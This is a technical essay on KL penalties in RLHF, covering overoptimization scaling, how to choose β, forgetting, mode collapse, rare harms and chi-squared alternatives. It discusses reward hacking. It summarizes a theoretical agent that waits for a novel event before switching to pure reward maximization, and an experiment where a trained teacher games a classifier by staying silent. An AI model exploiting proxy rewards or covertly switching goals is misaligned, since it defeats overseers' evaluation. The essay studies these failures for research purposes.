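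The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained the proxies on increasing amounts of this data. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they applied best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest gold reward. They then repeated the test, this time reweighting the same answers with the optimal policy formula.

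With noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, explaining 57% and 80% respectively for the smallest proxy under best-of-n. √(log M) and log M were harder to tell apart. For the smallest proxy the two fits were statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M was marginally better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) did better in the tests.

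These fits concern the height of the peak. The advice on where to set K comes from the theorem, whose ceiling levels off when K passes log(pM) and does not turn down. This explains why more divergence stops helping, but the harm from going further comes from defects in real reward models, which the theorem leaves out. The normal distribution is also an idealization, since gold scores were skewed on all four prompts the team examined. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as untested. The lack of tests on policy training is the more serious gap for a designer who wants a number, because reinforcement learning uses so many more nats than best-of-n.

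Collecting fresh comparisons during training is another way to support more divergence. Gao and colleagues predicted that if a and b stayed the same in every round and the distances d added up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the gold reward. Under the same assumptions, k rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would give k times the gain of one round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank as they retrained the reward model, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The assumption that distances add up across rounds also fails for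 one of the more robust variants, because it restarts from the reference policy each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

### The coefficient a designer should choose

These curves make it possible to say what β ought to be. Let G(K) be the gold reward at a divergence of K, and let C(K) be the drift cost, meaning any loss from divergence itself that the gold reward leaves out, such as forgotten skills. The designer wants the K that maximizes G(K) − C(K). At that point the last nat adds as much gold reward as it costs in drift:

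G′(K) = C′(K).

A converged training run instead settles where V′(K) = β, as the previous section showed. To bring it to the right place, she has to set β to the slope of the proxy frontier at the best K. Adding and subtracting G′(K) splits this slope into two parts:

β = [V′(K) − G′(K)] + C′(K).

The term in brackets is the marginal proxy reward minus the marginal gold reward, which is how much the proxy overstates the value of the last nat of divergence. It corrects for error in the reward. Only the second term, the marginal drift cost, is a cost of divergence itself. If the reward is exact, the bracketed term is zero and β equals the drift cost per nat, which is the rule derived earlier for that case.

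For an illustration, keep the reinforcement-learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4, and let the proxy gain be 1.5·d, which is the square-root growth that normally distributed rewards produce. Using one gold curve for every β relies on the finding that gold reward depends only on the divergence. The best choices for four levels of drift cost are then:

| Drift cost per nat | Best K (nats) | Best β | Part of β that corrects the reward |
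|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 10.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

If drift does 0.02 of harm per nat, that harm makes up only 9% of the best β, yet it cuts the best divergence almost in half. The gold curve is so flat near its peak that even a small extra harm justifies stopping much sooner. The size of β is therefore a poor guide to how much harm divergence does. In this example, a designer who took the whole coefficient of 0.23 as the harm per nat would overestimate it more than tenfold.

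The formula can also be written in terms of a quantity that she can estimate. Khalaf and colleagues show that when a method weights answers by the exponential of their scores, true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy reaches zero. Let s be the slope of a regression of gold reward on proxy reward among the trained model's own answers. As 1/β rises, expected gold reward grows at the rate of the covariance between the two rewards, and KL divergence grows at the rate Var(r)/β. The last nat therefore adds β·s in gold reward. Setting this equal to the drift cost per nat, λ, gives

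β = λ/s.

If half the variance of the scores is independent, normally distributed noise, s is 0.5 and the right β is twice the drift cost. If the drift cost is zero, such noise does not justify a penalty, because gold reward still rises with every nat of divergence. Without a drift cost, a penalty helps only if s falls to zero somewhere, so that higher scores stop predicting higher quality.

To estimate s, she needs gold scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues collect these scores once, for calibration, and then choose the selection strength that maximizes the true reward. In a constructed test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. The calibrated method, which picks among n answers with probabilities that rise with their scores, got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The same approach could set β for a modest divergence.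 At a large divergence, the trained model's answers are too rare in a sample from the reference policy to estimate anything.

Since the first part of β exists only because the reward is wrong, a better reward should shrink it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives some support for this. It reports that a policy trained on an ordinary proxy reward with a KL penalty had a win rate of 40.2% at 9.2 nats. Without the penalty, the policy moved 192.6 nats and its win rate fell to 7.2%. When the reward model was trained not to overrate unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without a penalty than with one.

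A win rate measures the harm from drift only if the judge can detect what the model has lost. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues studied, 94% of the stories from the policy with the best gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalize this repetition.

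## What a model loses as it moves from its reference policy

As a model drifts from its reference policy, its stories can become repetitive and it can forget skills. If KL divergence measures what a model loses under a strong incentive, these losses should grow as the divergence grows, and limiting the divergence should limit them.

### The alignment tax

The first well-known case is InstructGPT. After RLHF, the model did worse on some public language benchmarks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding a term to the training objective:

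J(π) + γ · E[log π(x)]

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of the new term. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the division of labor: the KL penalty was there to limit overoptimization of the reward model, and the pretraining term to repair the benchmarks. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, the pretraining term substantially reduces the tax.

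The repair is also a kind of closeness penalty. Up to a constant, E[log π(x)] is the negative KL divergence of the pretraining text's distribution from the model's. The repair therefore penalizes distance from the pretraining text's distribution rather than from π0, and it applies on that text. The usual penalty compares the two policies only on RLHF prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain how the model handles other text.

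Ouyang and colleagues found that the KL penalty was still useful after they mixed in pretraining data. People rated the answers poorly when β was 0 and when it was 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. These ratings reflect both drift and errors in the reward, so we cannot tell from them how much of β was needed to prevent the loss of skills.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

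To isolate drift, researchers train a model on tasks with checkable answers and then test it on unrelated ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some runs used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. Others used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers, here mostly from larger models. The researchers measured forgetting with six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no forgetting, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill but weakened old ones.

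Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to KL divergence on the new task's prompts. Their main measure is the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), which averages over the reference policy's answers. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse KL, KL(π‖π0).

The paper's most thorough test of the idea used a small network that classifies images. The network first learned to label both handwritten digits and clothing. It was then trained further on the digits alone, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and tested on how well it still recognized clothing. A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, and the size of the change in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%. The 96% figure that Lambert quotes in his textbook comes from the image network.

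In one experiment, many labelings of the digits were equally correct, so Shenfeld and colleagues computed the one closest to the original network's behavior and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. Changing only the labels changed both the divergence and the forgetting, which is good evidence that the divergence affected forgetting rather than just correlating with it, at least in a network of this size.

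Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its reference policy because it trains on the model's own answers, which researchers call on-policy data. If the reference policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the nearest policy that is always correct drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions, at a reverse KL of −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats. If a teacher instead supplies one particular correct answer, which the reference policy gives only 1% of the time, a model that always copies it is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is 3.7 nats more.

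Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less but found a weaker link with KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. The table gives the average points lost on other tasks, with forward KL on the training task in brackets, for the two smallest models:

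| Model and training task | Imitating its own correct answers | Imitating a larger model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
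| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Reinforcement learning has the lowest divergence and the smallest loss in every row. But between the two kinds of imitation, the one with the larger divergence has the larger loss in only two of the six rows. Across the whole table, the correlation between KL and loss is 0.52, so a linear fit on KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in loss. The rank correlation is similar, at 0.54, so extreme values don't explain the weak fit.

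The loss per nat of KL varies widely in these figures. Qwen lost 4.7 points per nat when it learned general knowledge from its own answers. Llama lost 0.02 points per nat when it learned arithmetic from a larger model, a rate more than 200 times lower. If λ is the loss per nat of drift, a value measured on one task would be useless on the other.

Chen and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The two gave similar combinations of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The protection against forgetting came mainly from on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning gained much of this protection when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. In one extreme case, imitation training on arithmetic puzzles reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate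 in a test of conversation from 41.6% to zero, while reinforcement learning on the same puzzles left it at 42.0%.

On-policy data does not guarantee retention. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new behavior was far from anything it already did. Imitation can be harmless if the teacher resembles the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. A smaller Qwen model that imitated it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on a set of difficult science questions outside the training task, but a Gemma model that learned from the same teacher forgot much more broadly.

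In two further studies from 2026, models at similar distances from the original forgot different amounts, or the more distant model forgot less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. After the second stage, the model had more of its earlier skills than after the first, even though its forward KL from the original was larger. They propose that forgetting depends on whether training preserves the network's internal circuits. Reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between words) in the original circuit, and imitation kept 52%. But they identified these heads with chemistry questions, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about other skills.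 They also measured KL on the benchmarks for old skills, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task.

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, deliberately damaged a 0.6-billion-parameter model with aggressive imitation training on school mathematics, then used it to teach a student model. The student began each answer and the teacher continued it. The teacher and student ended almost equally far from the original model, at 0.01093 and 0.01092, but the teacher kept 83% of its earlier benchmark scores and the student kept 95%. Nie measured distance by comparing the words in sampled texts rather than by KL, and such a crude measure may miss real differences. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any sort of distance determines forgetting.

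Other researchers already treat the link between KL and forgetting as settled. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a training method between imitation and reinforcement learning, uses average KL from the base model to estimate forgetting. Its benchmark scores are consistent with this, since imitation moves furthest from the base model and forgets most. But KL works best for comparing different methods, so these scores give no reason to trust it for comparing models trained with the same method.

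### Repairs outside the training prompts

Training a model on mathematics can damage its poetry only because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. KL on the new task can therefore predict forgetting only to the extent that larger changes in behavior on that task tend to cause larger changes on other tasks. How much behavior on other tasks changes depends on how training changes the weights.

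Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, control the spillover directly with a method called Subspace Tuning. A weight matrix responds strongly to some input directions and weakly to others. Subspace Tuning blocks changes to the strongest 99% of these directions and trains the model only in the rest. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on science questions lowered Qwen3 models' scores on earlier skills by 30 to 40 points. With Subspace Tuning, models of 8 billion parameters or more stayed within about 1% of their original level and learned the new task at least as well. Forward KL from the original model, measured on Wikipedia text, was also 2 to 4 times smaller.

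In experiments by Chavan and colleagues, models that diverged less from the reference policy retained more of their old skills, but adding a reverse KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning did not produce that retention. A weak penalty failed to prevent forgetting, and a strong one hindered learning of the new skill without preserving the old ones.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite. A KL coefficient of 0.001 substantially reduced forgetting with little downside, and the best results came from combining the penalty with replay, which means continuing to train on text like the original training data. With replay and a coefficient of 0.01, forgetting almost disappeared and the model learned the new task only slightly less well. Its experiments trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged,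 which may partly explain the disagreement. Neither result shows what a penalty does in reinforcement learning, where on-policy data already keeps the model close to its reference policy.

The data on which developers compute the KL penalty may matter more than the penalty's size. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) points out that a KL penalty on the current task cannot guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge. It reports that open-source reasoning models had become worse at perceiving images and staying faithful to their input, and it uses replay to preserve general skills in two vision-language models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of using replayed text. Using a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on that text close to its old ones prevented more forgetting than training the model to predict the text again. This penalty limits divergence on the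 skills the developer wants to keep rather than on the task being rewarded.

A simple model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why replay matters so much for imitation. It represents a language model as a mixture of an old behavior and a new one. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the old behavior's weight to zero, because the old behavior never appears in the data. If replay makes a fraction λ of the data old, the old behavior ends with a weight of exactly λ. If the two behaviors do not overlap and the target includes both, KL-regularized reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old one.

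Developers can also merge models after training, for example by averaging a trained model's weights with those of its reference policy. This moves the trained model part of the way back to the reference, so it probably lowers KL as well. If averaging restored old skills, that would not show that a model can regain them without lowering KL.

### Two equally good answers

A model can keep every skill and still lose variety, giving the same answer each time. *RLHF Deciphered* lists low entropy, meaning little variety in the outputs, as a known characteristic of models after RLHF. GX-Chen and colleagues go further in the title of a 2026 paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, which Shah and colleagues cite. Mode collapse is the loss of all but one kind of answer. A worked example shows how the objective itself can produce it.

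Suppose the reference policy gives answer A half the time, answer B 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. A and B each score 1, and wrong answers score 0. The KL penalty keeps B in the optimal policy, but because A and B score the same, A stays ten times as common as B whatever the value of β. At β = 1, the model gives A 70% of the time and B 7%. At β = 0.1, it gives A 91% of the time and B 9%.

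KL divergence is a poor guide to variety here. These four policies are all perfectly accurate:

| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | KL(π‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old proportions | 91% | 9% | 0.60 |
| Only A | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 1.15 |
| Only B | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

The most varied policy is further from the reference than the one that never answers B. Losing B adds only 0.095 nats to the divergence, which lowers the training objective by less than 0.01 at β = 0.1. The KL penalty therefore does little to stop a training run from drifting into always answering A.

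The problem is worse when scores are nearly equal. If A scores 1.05 and B scores 1, B makes up 5.7% of answers at β = 0.1 but only about one in 1,500 at β = 0.01. Even if the scores are right, a user who hardly cares about a difference of 0.05 will see A almost every time at the lower β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives every answer a positive probability if the reference policy does. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of only 1 in 1,500 still meets that standard. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward. On that account, the KL term only opposes the pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

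The pressure appears in the same example when there is no penalty. Assume that the model has one adjustable number for each answer and that training takes small steps up the gradient of expected reward. The logarithm of the ratio of A to B then grows at a rate proportional to

(share of A − share of B) · (1 − accuracy).

The common answer receives more reinforcement because the model tries it more often. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the model gives B, the rarer correct answer, 1.2% of the time, down from 5%. A policy with the same accuracy and the original ratio between the correct answers would give B 9% of the time. The two policies' distances from the reference differ by only 0.06 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning finds the nearest fully accurate policy, which would preserve the ratio. But their theorem assumes that each update nearly reaches its target,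 and small steps don't.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a success counts for less if the model already produces it often. Outcomes then occur in proportion to their rewards, so A and B are equally likely in the example. That policy is 1.15 nats from the reference, nearly twice as far as the policy that keeps the old proportions. A designer who wants variety may therefore have to allow more divergence.

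### Faults that a model keeps by staying close

Staying close to the reference policy also preserves its mistakes. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β at 0.2, the optimal policy is 99.5% accurate on a question that the reference policy gets right 55% of the time. Accuracy reaches only 60% if the reference policy is right 1% of the time, and 1.5% if it is right once in 10,000 attempts. The penalty reduces accuracy most where the reference policy is least accurate, even though the reward is exact and the reference policy's behavior on these questions isn't worth preserving.

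*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits forward KL into three terms, which measure changes in overall accuracy, in the mix of correct answers, and in the mix of wrong answers. Only the second protects anything a designer is likely to want, so the paper's method penalizes that term alone. In theory, the method's optimum is perfectly accurate and keeps correct answers in their original proportions. The paper reports a better balance between new and old skills than existing penalties achieve. However, the method needs a way to check answers, and if the reference policy gives correct answer A ten times as often as correct answer B, it would still preserve that ratio.

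An overconfident reference policy can prevent learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes tests with a reference policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the researchers narrowed the range of actions around that average, the KL term and its gradients exploded, and training became unstable or stopped improving. A reference language model that almost never gives a particular answer poses the same difficulty, because raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

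KL on the new task tracks forgetting better than it tracks the other losses, mainly in comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation. It is much less reliable among imitation runs or across tasks, and it can rise when variety improves. Replay and Subspace Tuning reduced forgetting, but the KL penalty on replayed text and the restriction on weights also kept the model's predictions closer to the old ones. The clearest cases of better retention without a smaller distance from the reference policy are the second training stage of Rojas Nunez and colleagues and Nie's student model. Both involve small models, and neither study used the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive.

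## Where KL divergence misjudges the harm

Two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy can do very different amounts of damage. In the evidence on forgetting, the loss per nat varied more than 200-fold between models and tasks. KL divergence is more clearly a poor measure of harms that the reference policy almost never causes, because it is an average and a rare answer adds little to it.

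### Rare events

Suppose the reference policy gives harmful answers of some kind with probability p0, and the trained model gives them with probability p1. The least KL divergence that can produce this change is

p1·log(p1/p0) + (1 − p1)·log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

The full divergence also counts changes in the relative probabilities of answers within each group, harmful and harmless. That part is never negative, and it is zero if training multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by one factor and that of every harmless answer by another.

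Raising the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but over a million replies it increases the number of harmful answers from about 1 to about 10,000. A model that opens half its replies with "Certainly" and half with "Sure" would diverge by the same 0.08 nats if it started using "Certainly" 70% of the time. If each harmful answer costs the designer 1,000 units, the first change costs her about 120 units per nat and the second costs nothing, so no single value of λ, the cost per nat, fits both.

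A small scoring error can cause such a change. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answers one time in a hundred if the reward model scores them 0.92 above everything else. If it scores them 1.38 above, they make up half of all replies, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 6.2 nats.

A KL budget only loosely limits how common a rare harm can become. Within 2 nats, training can raise the rate of a harm from one in a million replies to 18%. If the reference policy causes the harm only once in a trillion replies, the same budget still allows 8%. Making the harm a million times rarer under the reference policy only roughly halves the worst case, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the harm's initial probability.

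Averaging the KL divergence over prompts hides even more. Suppose the harm can arise on only one prompt in 1,000, and training raises the probability of the harmful response there from one in a million to certainty. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but this adds only 0.014 nats to the average.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The insurance argument for the KL penalty requires the average of exp(e/β) over the reference policy's answers to be at most 1, where e is the scoring error. This average is infinite at every β if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

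Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail badly when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. In that case, for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget has an average score above the target.

Their proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each answer above the threshold scores more than t, so together these answers add about c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p0), where p0 is the original probability of scoring above t. When the scores have a heavy tail, log(1/p0) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

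For an illustration, let the chance of a score above x be 1/x³ for x of 1 or more, and let c be 10:

| Threshold | Share above it under π0 | Share above it after training | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence falls. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.02 nats would allow a gain of only 0.17.

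These gains may not reflect any real improvement. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the reference policy's. A heavy-tailed error can therefore let the proxy reward rise without limit while quality stays at the reference policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

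Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality are much less dangerous. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp((quality + error)/β), which splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error. If their averages are finite, training raises quality as much as it would without error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality also has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

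To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were also approximately normal. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

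Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also used a search algorithm to find text that Starling scored highly. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 in average score. There are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the search covered a tiny fraction of them, so it cannot rule out a heavier tail.

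The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that a run with a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and divergence. They are more worried about runs that cap the divergence, where a model that already earns a huge reward from occasional exploits would gain little more by maintaining the quality of its other answers.

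Their measurements also leave unexplained why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which should not happen if reward models have light tails and independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except among answers within one standard deviation of average quality, where it is large but averages zero. The highest scores then come almost entirely from answers in that range. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality returns to zero as selection gets stricter. A direct calculation gives a limit of one standard deviation instead, but in both cases stricter selection eventually stops raising average quality.

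A designer can remove a heavy tail by limiting the score to a fixed range, as the reward-shaping method described earlier does. This works less well when real outcomes have heavy tails. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

The KL penalty rules out a harm completely if the reference policy would never cause it. But a language model learns to imitate people from a limited sample of their writing, and it gives some probability to things those people would never do.

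*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap between an imitator and the people it imitates can defeat the KL penalty. Suppose trusted people never take some action, their imitator takes it once in 1,000 times, and the RL-trained model copies the imitator exactly. The RL-trained model's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Training an imitator makes it give high probability to what people did, but doesn't ensure that it gives zero probability to what they would refuse to do.

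Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen, with more weight on shorter programs. A program that predicts human behavior well can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to maximizing reward if some unprecedented event occurs. Before the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can lower the altered program's weight relative to the original's. If the addition takes 20 bits to write, the altered program keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight.

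An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then following the altered program. In the 20-bit illustration, the switch adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life, because once the agent has switched, the imitator predicts that it will continue. In the theorem, the limit depends on the length of the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a target value for the policy, not on how cautious the people were or how long the agent acts.

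More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real language model is an ideal imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. One copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher, and the original model played the student. The teacher's reward was higher when a small classifier judged the student's replies to be more positive. With a fixed KL coefficient, either the reward outweighed the penalty once the teacher found a good strategy or the teacher never started learning, so the researchers switched to a hard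 KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher changed from double to single line spacing to fit more of these replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

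A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so they conclude that the trained teacher was further from real people than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

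The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would not show, with only a small KL penalty. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple. The agent's strategy was also unhelpful but not dangerous.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If three models assign silence probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 1%, an equally weighted average would be about 0.4%, but the pessimistic imitator uses 0. The lowest probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

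If the set includes an accurate model of the people being imitated, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of those people. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and keeping a system this close to human behavior might limit how far it can surpass people.

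### Chi-squared divergence

Another response is to keep the reference policy and change the measure of distance. Chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π0) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of π(y)/π0(y) − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An answer that has become 10,000 times as probable adds 9.2 to the KL average and 9,999 to the chi-squared average, each weighted by how often the trained model gives that answer. In the heavy-tailed table above, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats from the first row to the last, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 to a million.

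Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this measure to guarantee a minimum true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the reference policy's answers, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ).

To see why, we can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. No policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than that quantity's standard deviation times √χ², which limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the error. This argument holds if the error has finite variance, even if its tail is heavy, so it covers the example in the heavy-tailed table.

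For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the guarantee can stop ruling out a loss of true reward at a small KL divergence. If the scores are normally distributed and ρ is 0.9, a policy that gains one standard deviation in proxy reward, at 0.5 nats, is sure to gain at least 0.48 in true reward. Beyond about 1.4 nats, the bound falls below zero. The true reward may still be rising at that point, but its correlation with the proxy under the reference policy is no longer enough to prove it.

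Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model for true reward and a small one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37 on true reward. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, and either penalty prevented the collapse. With the best coefficient for each, the median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. That difference is small compared with the noise, because results with the KL penalty varied more between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

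In tasks with many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. One simulated task was to give insulin to patients with diabetes, using a proxy that put too much weight on saving money. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but took patients far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions did not improve on the reference policy with either divergence, while penalizing differences in the situations patients reached reduced the loss by about a third with both. The two comparisons are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for AI agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

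*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to direct preference optimization. Its method, χPO, replaces log(π/π0) in the training formula with π/π0 + log(π/π0). If nearly all of the reference policy's answers score 0 and a very rare one scores 1, then with β at 0.1 the usual formula makes the rare answer about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference policy, while χPO makes it about 9 times as probable.

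Their worked example shows why this helps when data are scarce. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The rest of the time, it gives a worthless answer. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither unusual answer appears in the data, so the learner might credit the wrong one with the high reward.

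With this mistake and β at 0.1, the KL-regularized policy gives the worthless unusual answer 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.26. The decent answer's share falls from 50% to 40%, even though it is the best answer in the data. The chi-squared version gives the decent answer 93% of the time and earns 0.47. Tuning β raises the KL-regularized policy's average to about 0.42 at this sample size, but the best β depends on mistakes that the designer cannot see.

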